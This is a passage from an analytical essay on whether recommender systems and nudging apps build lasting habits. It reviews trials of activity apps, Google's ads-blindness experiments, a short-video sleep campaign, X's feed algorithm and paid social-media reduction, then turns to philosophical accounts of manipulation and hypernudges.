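Most comparisons, including the one in Singapore, are between personalised messages and no messages. To isolate the effect of personalisation, researchers have to send other people similar messages chosen in a cruder way. The PEARL trial, which Lee and colleagues (2025) ran with 13,463 Fitbit users, did this with four groups. One received no messages, another received messages picked at random, a third received messages chosen by fixed rules, and the fourth received messages with content and timing chosen by reinforcement learning.

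After one month, the reinforcement learning group was taking 296 more steps a day than the group without messages, 218 more than the random group and 238 more than the fixed-rules group. Random messages added only about 80 steps, so most of the benefit came from learning which messages to send. After two months, the advantage over no messages was 210 steps. The main analysis included 7,711 people, just over half of those who enrolled. The gain was about 5% of what participants had walked before.

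The DIAMANTE trial lasted longer and involved people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* reports its results for 168 people over 24 weeks. By the end, daily steps had risen by an estimated 19% in the group whose messages a learning algorithm chose, compared with 1.6% in the group that received random messages and 3.9% in the group that had only the app. In this trial, sending random messages was no better than sending none.

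An earlier pilot study, *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, found that sending the same reminder every week did not increase walking, while sending messages chosen by a learning algorithm did. The algorithm's messages also varied in wording, so variety alone might explain some of the difference.

More elaborate personalisation doesn't always help. *Bloom* (2025) compared two versions of an activity app over four weeks, one with a coach based on a large language model and one without. People with the AI coach made more varied plans, averaging 3.8 types of activity compared with 2.5. But their daily steps rose by 692 fewer than the other group's, with a standard error of 432, so the trial found no advantage in steps, though it can't rule out a small one. This difference between plans and steps is a good reason to assess them separately.

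Personalisation can thus improve behaviour during a programme. PEARL, DIAMANTE and *Bloom* all measured steps while the messages or coaching continued, so they do not show whether personalisation also makes the improvement last.

### Why gains fade

A prompt can become the cue for a habit. If a woman goes for a walk whenever her phone buzzes, she may come to associate walking with the buzz instead of with the end of lunch. She then has something like a habit, but the app supplies the cue, so the cue disappears with the app. The office lights in Athens are an extreme case because the software switched them off itself.

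Feedback can play a similar part in energy saving. Koroleva and colleagues cite earlier research in which people went back to their old behaviour once feedback stopped. Their design includes occasional reminders long after the programme ends, and a card or board game that stays in the home as a physical reminder. A more direct remedy would be to mention an existing cue in every message, such as "when you finish lunch", and gradually send fewer messages. Comparing this with messages that stop abruptly would test whether the existing cue had come to prompt the behaviour without them.

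Novelty also wears off. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) reports a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week. The HeartSteps suggestions lost most of their effect within six weeks. *Effects of Mobile Health Care App "Asmile" on Physical Activity* found that people in Osaka who registered with the public health app walked more over the following 28 days, but the gain was smaller for those whom researchers could follow for 56, 84 or 112 days. The study drew on 80,689 users but had no randomised comparison group, and the people who kept recording steps for 112 days may differ from those who stopped.

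Volunteers tend to sign up when they are already keen to change. Across both groups in *Bloom*, people walked about 1,680 more steps a day during the study than before it. If the researchers had given everyone the AI coach and compared their step counts only with their own earlier ones, they would have concluded that the coach was very successful. Randomising volunteers solves this problem because both groups start equally keen.

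The Swiss energy studies could not solve it that way, since the households that used the apps had chosen to take part. Cellina matched the enCompass households with similar ones, but consumption records don't measure enthusiasm. Some of the saving may have come from a burst of motivation that led people to join, and some of the later relapse may have been that motivation returning to normal. In that case, the app would have had less effect during the programme than the 4.95% suggests, and so less effect to lose afterwards. Wemyss lists reaching people who are not already interested as an open problem, and results from volunteers don't reliably predict how those people would respond.

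The algorithms may be part of the reason effects fade, since many optimise short-term responses, such as how much someone walks in the next half-hour. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a trial, ADAPT, of an algorithm designed to help people stay active in the long term. The trial will follow 150 people in cardiac rehabilitation for about 36 weeks, and about half of them will receive the algorithm's suggestions. It has not yet produced results.

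### Repetition against variety

Repetition builds habits, so a recommender meant to build one should keep suggesting the same action. But people get bored and may delete the app long before the action becomes automatic. Ine Coppens and colleagues at Ghent University have studied this conflict in two sets of eight-week trials with inactive adults.

Coppens, Martens and De Pessemier describe the first in *Comparing Familiar with Inspiring Recommendations to Assist People in Moving More*. It compared two recommendation methods. One suggested activities similar to those a person had already liked. The other suggested activities that people with similar tastes had liked, which produces more surprises. The researchers expected the surprising suggestions to motivate people more.

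*Investigating different recommender algorithms in the domain of physical activity recommendations* (2025) found that the second method offered more variety, but participants rated the suggestions and their own motivation about equally well with both. In both groups, participants came to prefer more variety as they completed more activities. Only 30 of the 88 people who started lasted eight weeks, despite the offer of 30 euros for doing so. Ratings and motivation rose over time, but this may partly reflect people who disliked the app dropping out. Because everyone received recommendations, the study can't show whether either method made people more active than they would have been without them.

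The later trials let people choose their activities. In *Explaining Decision-Making between Exploration and Repetition*, Coppens, De Pessemier and Martens offered each person a list of six, half of them new and half that the person had already done. At first people mostly picked new ones, but the researchers' model predicted that from about day 15 they would repeat an old one instead. Part of this shift comes from the study's design, because nobody had an activity to repeat on the first day. People were also more likely to try something new in the afternoon or evening and on Sundays.

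These results may be compatible, although people wanted more variety over time in one study and more repetition in the other. Someone can be happy to repeat a favourite walk and still want the rest of the list to be less predictable. The preference for repetition was also strongest for simple activities, such as walking during breaks, while people continued to like new workouts and places.

Neither preference amounts to a habit. The 62 people in the later trials recorded 457 activities in eight weeks, or about seven each, and only 169 of those were repeats. In the study by Lally and colleagues, habits took a median of 66 days to form, even though participants aimed for daily repetition. With fewer than three repeats per person, spread over different activities and times of day, a habit would have had little chance to form.

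Designers may be able to keep a routine interesting without disrupting the habit, because they can vary the cue, the action and the message separately. Duolingo changes the wording of its reminders while asking for the same daily lesson. A walking app could likewise suggest a walk after lunch every weekday, change the route or the message, and leave new sports for Sunday afternoons. A trial could measure whether a varied walk becomes automatic as quickly as an identical one, if it lasted well beyond eight weeks and asked people how automatic the walk had become.

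## Do commercial feeds change habits or only reveal them?

Habits need repetition, and commercial feeds provide plenty of it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports that the average user of one large Chinese short-video app receives about 400 videos a day and watches 120 of them for at least five seconds. In contrast, people in the later Ghent trials recorded about seven activities each in eight weeks. Feeds therefore have many chances to build habits, but showing that they do is hard because people also pick feeds that suit the habits they already have.

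A company's logs can't show whether its feed changes habits or only reveals them, for the reasons given in the first section. A larger log doesn't help, since a million subscribers who all start watching later at night might just be on holiday. An A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups, can show that one version caused more late viewing. But while the test runs, its result mixes people's immediate response to what they see with any lasting change in their habits. For example, viewers who get more cliffhangers may stay up late only because of that night's cliffhangers. A persistence test, which returns both groups to the same version, can show whether their habits have changed.

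### How Google measured learned behaviour

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google did this with the ads on its search page. The researchers wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general, which they call ads blindness. Before the experiment, two random groups of browsers received the same ads, to check that the groups were alike. One group then received different ads, usually for about three months. Both groups then received the same ads again during a "post-period", so any remaining difference had to come from what people had seen during the experiment.

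Suppose Google doubles the number of ads for one group. That group will probably click on a smaller share of them, but perhaps only because the extra ads are less relevant. If in the post-period, when both groups see the same number of ads again, the group clicks on 2.7% of ads and the comparison group on 3.0%, the people who saw more ads have become 10% less willing to click.

To avoid waiting months for an answer, the researchers also tracked the change as it happened. Each day they showed the new selection of ads to a different random set of browsers, for that day only. These people saw the same kind of ads as the long-term group but were used to the ordinary ones, so the difference between the two groups measured what the long-term group had learned so far. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off,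 much like the automaticity ratings that Lally and colleagues collected.

In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that the quality of the ads, measured by how relevant an ad was and how good the page behind it was, predicted the change in clicking. Browsers that keep the same identifying cookie for months may belong to unusual people, but they argue that such a bias wouldn't explain the link with ad quality. Google later halved the number of ads on its mobile search page over two years, with good results for the business, although a short test might well have favoured more ads.

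Ignoring the ads at the top of a page could be a habit cued by the layout or a sensible judgement that the ads aren't worth reading, and clicks alone can't show which. But the experiments do show that a commercial system changed people's behaviour, and that the change outlasted the ads that caused it.

The method is harder to apply to a personalised feed. A company can give both groups the same ranking rule again, but they will still see different videos because the recommender now has different histories for them. If behaviour from the experiment continues, the cause may be a change in the people or in the recommender's record of them.

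### A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Luo and colleagues' experiment illustrates the problem. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the Chinese short-video platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night use. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, in which they told viewers that it was late and time to go to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. Between 1 am and 5 am, it ranked the reminder videos for these users by

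score = usual score + b,

where b is a fixed bonus. The bonus stopped as soon as one reminder had appeared in the person's feed, so each person received at most one boosted video. The bonus also didn't guarantee that a reminder would appear. About 18.5% of the campaign group received one, compared with 2.3% of the other users, who could still come across the clips in the ordinary way.

The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half from the campaign group and half from a comparison group. The two groups had used the app about equally in the week before the campaign. During it, the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 am and 5 am than the comparison group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Viewing of live streams, which the bonus didn't affect, stayed the same. So did total use among people who never opened the app between 1 am and 5 am that week.

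These averages cover the whole campaign group, but most of its members never received a reminder. The campaign raised the share who received one by 16.2 percentage points. If it affected people only through the reminders, it increased late-night viewing by about 91% (14.75% / 0.162) among those who received one because of the bonus, and the paper's fuller calculation gives 93%. One short clip asking people to go to bed is very unlikely to have nearly doubled their late-night viewing by its message alone.

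The researchers followed both groups for eight more weeks. The table shows how much more the campaign group used the app than the comparison group. (The figures for the campaign week differ slightly from those above because they come from weekly totals.)

| Week | Use between 1 am and 5 am | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
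| 6 weeks later | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no detectable difference |

The late-night effect is clear in every week. The lasting effect on total use is less certain, since the estimate was not statistically significant at the 5% level in three of the first six weeks after the campaign.

The reminder may have worked for some people. Among those who had not used the app late at night in the previous week, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group than in the comparison group, though this result is borderline. The increase came from people who were already using the app late at night.

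### A new habit or a better match?

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign revealed tastes the recommender had missed. Before the campaign, the recommender showed some people few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether they liked them. The bonus made it show these people one, much as a bandit algorithm occasionally tries an uncertain option. When people watched the clip, the recommender began showing them more related videos, and it continued after the bonus ended.

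The feeds did change in that direction. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the campaign group's recommendations than of the comparison group's. The share of anime was 2.5% larger, and the share of books was 2.4% smaller. The categories that gained most had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. The campaign would hardly have had this effect if it had only amused people or reminded them of the app.

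However, the share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%, much less than the share of games. The platform's ranking also depends on the time of day. If it recommends more games late at night, late viewing could have caused some of the change in the feeds instead of resulting from it. The researchers also expected the largest changes in the feeds of people who had previously received a moderate number of celebrity videos. Their estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

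The researchers reject habit as the explanation because it would have led people to repeat their old viewing patterns, not to see a different mix of videos. This is a good argument that the recommender changed, but the people may have changed too. A few extra late nights could strengthen a habit of opening the app when lying awake at 1 am, which might increase viewing of every kind. People did become more likely to watch recommended videos in almost all categories. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a better choice of videos within each category, but a stronger habit of watching could produce the same result. They also point out that live-stream viewing didn't rise. This is evidence against a stronger attachment to the whole app, but people could still have formed a stronger habit of swiping through the feed.

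The matching explanation still has better support, because the researchers observed the change in the feeds directly and one week is a short time to form a habit. The platform could test this explanation by deleting the campaign week from the viewing histories of half the campaign group. If their extra late-night viewing stopped, the recommender had been sustaining it, but if it continued, they had acquired a habit, or at least a new taste.

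A better match here means only that people watched more. Luo and colleagues did not measure how people slept or ask whether they were glad they had stayed up.

### When a setting preserves the effect

A feed can also have lasting effects through the settings people choose while using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied this on X (formerly Twitter) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X users could choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of these feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some had to switch feeds, and the rest kept the one they already had.

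Among people who started on X's chronological feed, 82% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who didn't switch. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations, but their party allegiance and hostility to the other party didn't change detectably. The algorithmic feed showed more conservative posts than the chronological feed, and 11.7% of those who switched ended up following at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't.

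Switching the algorithm off did not have the opposite effects of switching it on. People who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed held much the same political views and followed the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed. Their use of X fell slightly, but the difference was statistically borderline.

The researchers' explanation is that people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. To check this, they compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm with those of people who had never switched. The first group's feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who turned the algorithm off again would therefore still see many posts from accounts it had led them to follow.

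Gauthier and colleagues did not follow the same people through switching the algorithm on and then off, so the trial shows a lasting effect only indirectly, by comparing people who were switched on with others who were switched off. Participants had also chosen their original feed. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but people who make the effort to choose a chronological feed may respond differently to an algorithm.

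Even if the explanation is right, a lasting effect of this kind doesn't require a habit, because following an account takes one tap and changes every later feed.

The result may also explain earlier findings. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had already influenced whom those people followed. Meta's algorithms may also have had little effect on attitudes in the first place. Researchers could distinguish these explanations only by switching the algorithms on for people who have never used them.

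### Paying people to use social media less

If past use makes people want to use an app more, a break from it should make them want it less. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group earned $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use.

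During those weeks, they used the six apps for 56 fewer minutes a day than the comparison group, a 39% reduction. The difference shrank to 19 minutes a day, about a third of the original effect, in the three weeks after the payments ended, and to 12 minutes, about a fifth, in the three weeks after that.

Economists call this habit formation, and they mean something slightly different by it from psychologists. In the theory of addiction that Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, past use builds up a stock, and a larger stock makes further use more attractive:

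new stock = (1 − δ) × old stock + current use,

where δ (delta) is the share of the stock that fades in each period. If δ is 0.3 a week, someone who always uses an app for ten hours a week has a stock of about 33. After three weeks at six hours, the stock is down to about 25, so the app is less tempting for a while even after the payments stop.

This theory doesn't include cues, and the trial didn't test for them. Some of the people who cut down may have turned off notifications to earn more money and never turned them back on. Others may have received fewer replies from friends because they had posted less, and the recommenders had less recent behaviour to learn from. Each of these would reduce app use after the payments ended, even if people's habits had not weakened. The trial randomised payments but didn't vary the feeds, so it shows that use encourages more use but not how much the recommenders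 contribute.

In another part of the trial, Allcott and colleagues gave randomly chosen participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps. Once someone reached a limit, the app usually stayed blocked for the rest of the day. Limits were optional, but 78% of this group set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Over 12 weeks, the group used the six apps for 22 fewer minutes a day than people without the tool. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks.

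People who pay to restrict themselves seem to expect to otherwise use the apps more than they want to. The researchers combined both results in a model and estimated that such self-control problems caused 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than 22 minutes because, in the model, using an app less today also reduces the temptation to use it later. The 48-minute estimate depends on assumptions about how the stock fades and how people respond to it, while the 22 minutes was measured directly.

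The average hides large differences between people. In their later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also note that short-video feeds have spread widely since the trial, so the figures may not describe today's apps.

### Looking for addiction and lock-in without an experiment

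Some researchers have tried to get more out of logs by fitting a theory to them. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, applied the idea of an addictive stock to two collections of viewing records. One contained about a million views by 10,000 volunteers, and the other covered 1,411 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. The researchers fitted the equation

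p = a·C − ½·b·C² + w·C·T,

where p is an estimate of how much the person likes the current video, C is the time spent on it (on a logarithmic scale) and T is the stock built up by earlier videos in the same session. The number a stands for the initial benefit of watching and b for how quickly people have had enough. If w is positive, earlier watching makes further watching more rewarding, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of addiction. They found a positive w in both collections, and calculated that the appeal of watching peaked after 6.7 minutes in one and 4.9 minutes in the other. In data from an online shop, they found almost no such pattern.

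The equation can't detect a habit of returning to the app, because a session ends whenever someone takes a break of more than an hour. Even within a session the stock hardly accumulates, because the researchers' settings make the weights of neighbouring videos differ by a factor of ten, so a single video typically makes up about 90% of the stock. The estimate of liking also includes the share of the video the person watched, so watch time appears on both sides of the equation. Because nobody randomised anything, a positive w could mean that watching made people want more, that the recommender had found better videos, or that people who were enjoying themselves kept going.

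Xu and colleagues also trained a language model to imitate the viewers and gave it feeds with a wider mix of categories. The peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative. No real viewer received these feeds. A live experiment would also need to count return visits, because variety could shorten each session and still bring people back more often. At Pinterest, people who explored several subjects in depth were more likely to become regular users.

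*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) looks for change over a much longer period, using Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. It measures a "Barrier-to-Exit", which is how much rating activity it takes for a reader to show a change in taste. Each reader has a score for each kind of book, which rises as they rate more of those books and give them higher ratings. A reader's taste counts as changed when the score drops from above their usual range to below it, and the barrier is the sum of the scores in between. If a thriller fan's scores for thrillers run 30, 12, 10, 11 and 1, and the middle three are within the usual range, the barrier is 12 + 10 + 11 = 33.

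After adjusting for how active people were, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by 1.8% a year, or about 43% over 20 years. This is what one would expect if Amazon's recommender had made tastes harder to change, but Rystrøm acknowledges that the study doesn't provide a "smoking gun". The data don't include the recommendations, and Amazon's range of books and its customers changed enormously over the same period. The final analysis covers about 50,000 very active reviewers out of some 15 million people who rated books. It also leaves out everyone whose taste never changed, so a recommender that kept someone reading thrillers for good wouldn't affect the measure.

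### Habit or addiction?

Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media depend heavily on the definition. Allcott and colleagues define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems. The definition in the first section is narrower because it also requires signs such as craving and harm. The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the main American reference for psychiatric diagnosis, includes gambling disorder but not social media addiction.

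In the 2020 trial, 41% of participants said they often or always experienced at least one sign of the more severe kind of smartphone addiction. Anderson and Wood's Instagram survey found only 2% at risk of addiction. The two surveys asked different people about different things, but they also used very different thresholds, since one frequent sign was enough to count towards the 41%. The trial's list of possible signs included checking the phone immediately on waking, which more than 70% of participants did often or always. Without craving or harm, this is simply a strong habit, with waking as the cue and reaching for the phone as the action.

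The trial's results give each side something to point to. If people were content with their habits, they would have little reason to give up money for a tool that blocks their apps. On the other hand, a payment of $2.50 an hour was enough to cut use by 39%, which suggests that most participants could cut down without great difficulty. The payments also improved an overall index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations. The gains came mainly from better concentration, with no detectable change in happiness, anxiety or depression. For most of these people, "a habit they would like to weaken" seems a better description than addiction, although the 13% with more than 100 unwanted minutes a day may have a more serious problem. (What counts as addictive design in law is a separate matter.)

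The distinction also affects which remedies are likely to work. Someone who opens Instagram out of habit may open it less often after moving it off the home screen, because the icon was the cue, but someone with a craving would probably look for it.

### Experiments that found small effects

If people used feeds mainly out of habit, making the feeds more pleasant or less well targeted might have little effect on use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) tested both changes on 1,810 Facebook users who installed a browser extension. When the extension hid 82% of the ads, people spent only 6% more time on the platform. When it replaced targeted ads with untargeted ones, people clicked far fewer ads and used Facebook less in the long run. The small response to hiding ads is compatible with people using Facebook out of habit, whatever the feed contains. But the drop in use after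 the ads became less relevant suggests that people stay partly because the content suits them, which fits the matching explanation better.

Other studies suggest that people's own choices limit what a recommender can do. Gauthier and colleagues cite research on Google's search engine and on YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which a recommender shows people an ever narrower range of views. That research is weaker evidence about habits, because someone who watches videos until 2 am every night may still see a balanced range of views.

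## When is steering someone's habits manipulation?

To judge a system that steers habits, we need to know how it influences people as well as how much. A doctor who convinces a heavy smoker to quit changes that person's habits a great deal and does nothing wrong, but a dishonest salesman does something wrong even if the customer buys nothing. Philosophers call some kinds of influence manipulation, though they disagree about what those kinds have in common.

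### Persuading, coercing and nudging

Suppose a company wants its employees to walk after lunch. It could persuade them by explaining the health benefits. Persuasion, in the strict sense, means offering reasons that people can think about and reject. The company could also coerce them by threatening to dismiss anyone who stays indoors. Sunstein, in *Manipulation*, defines coercion as the threat or use of force, but is willing to include an employer's threat of dismissal. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) observes that persuasion and coercion both happen in the open, so people usually know when someone is trying to persuade or coerce them.

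A third option is to put a walking route at the top of the staff app's lunchtime page. This would be a nudge, a term popularised by Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. A nudge predictably changes people's choices through the setting in which they make them, without removing any option or changing their financial incentives much. The classic example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake. *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) points out that, by definition, a nudge must also be "easy and cheap to avoid".

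Most recommenders nudge people in this sense. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, listed 87 ways of nudging and noted that ordinary recommenders use at least two of them, by ranking some items above others and showing only part of the catalogue. But Thaler and Sunstein meant nudges to benefit the people who receive them, so on a strict reading, an airline website that steers customers towards extras they don't need isn't nudging them.

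The company could also have the app tell an employee that her colleagues are disappointed in her for staying at her desk, when nobody has noticed. She would still be free to stay there, and the walk would still do her good, but most people would call this manipulation. Manipulation is hard to define in general because the word also covers flattery, nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which work in quite different ways.

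### Hidden influence or induced mistakes?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because it is in plain sight and helps people think. The cafeteria's placement of fruit may be manipulative, since it relies on a bias that customers don't notice.

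This definition fits gradual steering well. A listener whose playlist changes slightly each week has little reason to suspect that the changes follow a direction. Susser and colleagues add that people stop paying attention to a device or app once they are used to it, so frequent use helps to hide its influence.

The definition doesn't easily cover open tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and hides nothing. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt or guilt others have usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. That is hard to believe of nagging, which works because the parent can't ignore it. An app that sends ten reminders in a day also pressures its user openly.

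In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation as trying to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions further from certain ideals. On his account, people ideally have true beliefs and attend to the relevant ones. Their strongest desires are for what they believe they have most reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation.

Two of Noggle's examples bear on habits. One is a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. The students had conditioned him to want to move without giving him any reason to. The other is temptation, which means trying to make someone most want something they believe is not the best choice. Noggle doesn't claim that conditioning always produces irrational desires. If a woman believes she ought to walk more, an app that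 rewards her walks until she wants to take them has brought her desires closer to the ideal.

Noggle's more recent version, from 2025, defines manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake can be a faulty belief or emotion, or giving in to pressure against one's better judgement. This definition covers nagging, but it may not explain every case. A parent who buys the phone to stop the nagging may have reasonably decided that a quiet evening is worth the money.

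Suppose a food-delivery app secretly rearranges its menus so that a man eats more vegetables, which he has been meaning to do for years. Susser and colleagues consider this manipulation, and they argue that it harms his process of deciding even though it makes him healthier. They compare him to someone whose lifelong bad habit suddenly disappears, and who is pleased but also confused and suspicious. On Noggle's 1996 account, nothing is wrong with the man's new desire because it matches what he believes he should do, so the app manipulates him only if it also misleads him. If the app instead sends him reminders until the tenth wears him down, that is manipulation on Noggle's later account but not on Susser and colleagues' account, which requires the influence to be hidden.

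Each definition misses cases that the other covers, so it seems safer to treat secrecy and induced mistakes as separate grounds for complaint. Lawmakers may not need an exact definition. According to the encyclopedia, Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation with only an approximate one.

### Does manipulation take away autonomy?

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation harms people by reducing their autonomy, meaning their capacity to make their own decisions for reasons they accept as their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests could show whether manipulative technology makes people less autonomous. The philosopher Sarah Buss similarly argues that a manipulator usually relies on the other person to make a choice, and so hasn't taken the choice away.

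The reply is a useful warning against assuming that every trick damages people's ability to run their lives, but it doesn't make the tricks acceptable. According to the encyclopedia, Massimo Renzo's explanation is that a manipulator makes another person's ability to respond to reasons serve the manipulator's own ends. A man who buys useless vitamins because of a lie can still reason, but the seller has used his reasoning against him.

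Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every case. An interrogator who tricks a terrorist into revealing a bomb's location has probably done the right thing. A more common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the objection to it. Susser and colleagues also accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm to autonomy, but they expect such cases to be rare.

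### Hypernudges

A cafeteria display nudges every customer in the same way. Yeung (2016) uses the term "hypernudge" for nudges that software personalises and continually updates. She contrasts Google Maps with a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps suggests a route to one driver, and if the driver ignores a turn, it works out a new route from the driver's position and the current traffic.

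Yeung describes three uses of the data that such a system collects. The software adjusts what each person sees in response to that person's behaviour, sends data back to the company for other purposes, and adjusts what everyone sees in line with population-wide trends. Mills objects that personalisation alone doesn't distinguish a hypernudge from a nudge. For example, a school district can use a short script to send students different reminders depending on how far they have got with a financial aid application. He therefore defines a hypernudge as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. A guidance path that the software replans after every refusal clearly meets this definition.

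Replanning makes it harder to satisfy the condition that a nudge should be cheap to avoid. Declining one song takes a second. But suppose a listener has a 5% chance of accepting each attempt to interest her in jazz, and the service makes 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that she declines them all is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08,

so she has a 92% chance of accepting at least one. Each refusal is cheap, but refusing the whole campaign takes constant attention. Mills lists this among three burdens that hypernudges may place on people. The others are having to understand the nudge and being the subject of the company's experiments.

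Yeung also stresses the imbalance of power, since a single change to Facebook's algorithm can affect millions of people at once. That is a good reason to watch such systems closely, but her own example of Google Maps shows that continual updating need not be manipulative, because the driver chose the destination.

### The argument from acceptance

People who build guidance paths can point out that nobody has to accept a recommendation. If someone accepted every step, what is there to complain about? The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

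1. The person freely accepted each recommendation.
2. Accepting each step amounts to accepting where the steps lead.
3. So the person consented to the outcome.

The subscriber whose last click of the evening moved from 22:30 to 23:30 accepted a delay of twenty minutes three times. If the company had asked her at the start whether she wanted to stay up an hour later, she might well have refused. These choices are consistent, because twenty minutes makes little difference the next morning and an hour may make a lot. Yeung describes a similar problem with personal data, where people struggle to judge the risk of each disclosure on its own because many of the harms are cumulative.

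So the second premise is false as it stands. However, people do not need to consent to every change in their tastes. Someone who browses in record shops for a year may become a jazz fan without ever agreeing to, and nobody has wronged her. Her consent becomes relevant when somebody else chooses the steps because of where they lead. A more defensible premise is that accepting the steps amounts to accepting the outcome if the person knows roughly where someone is leading them and can easily stop.

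Accepting a company's terms of service doesn't necessarily mean consenting to be steered. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy would take a person 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day. Even valid consent to the use of one's data doesn't waive the right not to be deceived, which requires separate consent. Yeung imagines two notices that Facebook might post. The first explains that an algorithm selects posts to serve the company's commercial success, which is too vague to authorise political steering. The second states that the algorithm encourages users to favour the candidates Facebook favours. Someone who read the second notice and kept using Facebook could be said to have agreed to the steering, but most people wouldn't read it.

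### Four cases with the same method

An energy app passes the revised test most easily. Suppose John installs one to cut his bills, and it leads him to reduce his water heating from 30 minutes to 28, then to 26. He accepted the goal before the app began steering him. But if the electricity supplier later changed the app so that he used power at times that suited the supplier and cost him more, his earlier agreement wouldn't cover the new goal. His agreement to a goal also doesn't make every means of reaching it acceptable. If the app exaggerated his savings to keep him motivated, it would be manipulating him on both Noggle's account and that of Susser and colleagues.

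A music teacher's student may know much less about the destination. Say she arrives with a love of film scores, and over two years the teacher picks pieces that bring her round to Bach. She couldn't have judged this target in advance, because learning to hear what is good in Bach is part of what the lessons are for. But she knows that the teacher is leading her, she came for that purpose, and she can ask about any piece and expect an honest answer. Consent can therefore cover a direction that someone else chooses, provided the person has knowingly handed over the choice. It wouldn't cover a teacher who took commission from a piano dealer and chose pieces that made the student's piano seem inadequate. (She may be glad of her new taste either way, but how much that later approval should count is disputed.)

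Whether the streaming service that has just bought a jazz catalogue is manipulating its listeners depends on what it tells them. If it says it chose the playlist to suit a listener's taste, she has a false belief about why some of the songs are there, and she would probably be more cautious if she knew they were being promoted. If the service announces that it has added a large jazz collection and offers the playlist as an introduction, the same songs in the same order are ordinary advertising. It is less clear that the first version exploits a weakness, which Susser and colleagues require for manipulation, since a liking for familiar music is hardly a flaw. The first version still seems wrong, but only slightly, because the worst likely result is that she listens to some jazz she wouldn't otherwise have chosen.

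The feed that lengthens late-night viewing casts doubt on the first premise as well as the second. Someone who is tired, believes she should be asleep and watches another clip anyway accepts it only in a weak sense. If the feed chose that clip because it was the most likely to keep her awake, this is close to what Noggle means by temptation. Many people seem to think their own use is excessive, like the trial participants who were willing to give up money to keep limits on their apps. But a nurse who has just finished a late shift may be content to watch at 1 am. A company that relies on clicks alone can't tell her from the viewer who believes she should be asleep.

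### What if nobody intended it?

The designers of the late-night feed may have trained it only to maximise viewing, and people stayed up later as a result. If manipulation requires an intention, it seems nobody has manipulated anyone. Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that technology can manipulate people whether or not it has intentions. The encyclopedia lists other possible answers. Some philosophers would say that such software manipulates people in a looser sense, or that its influence is only similar to manipulation.

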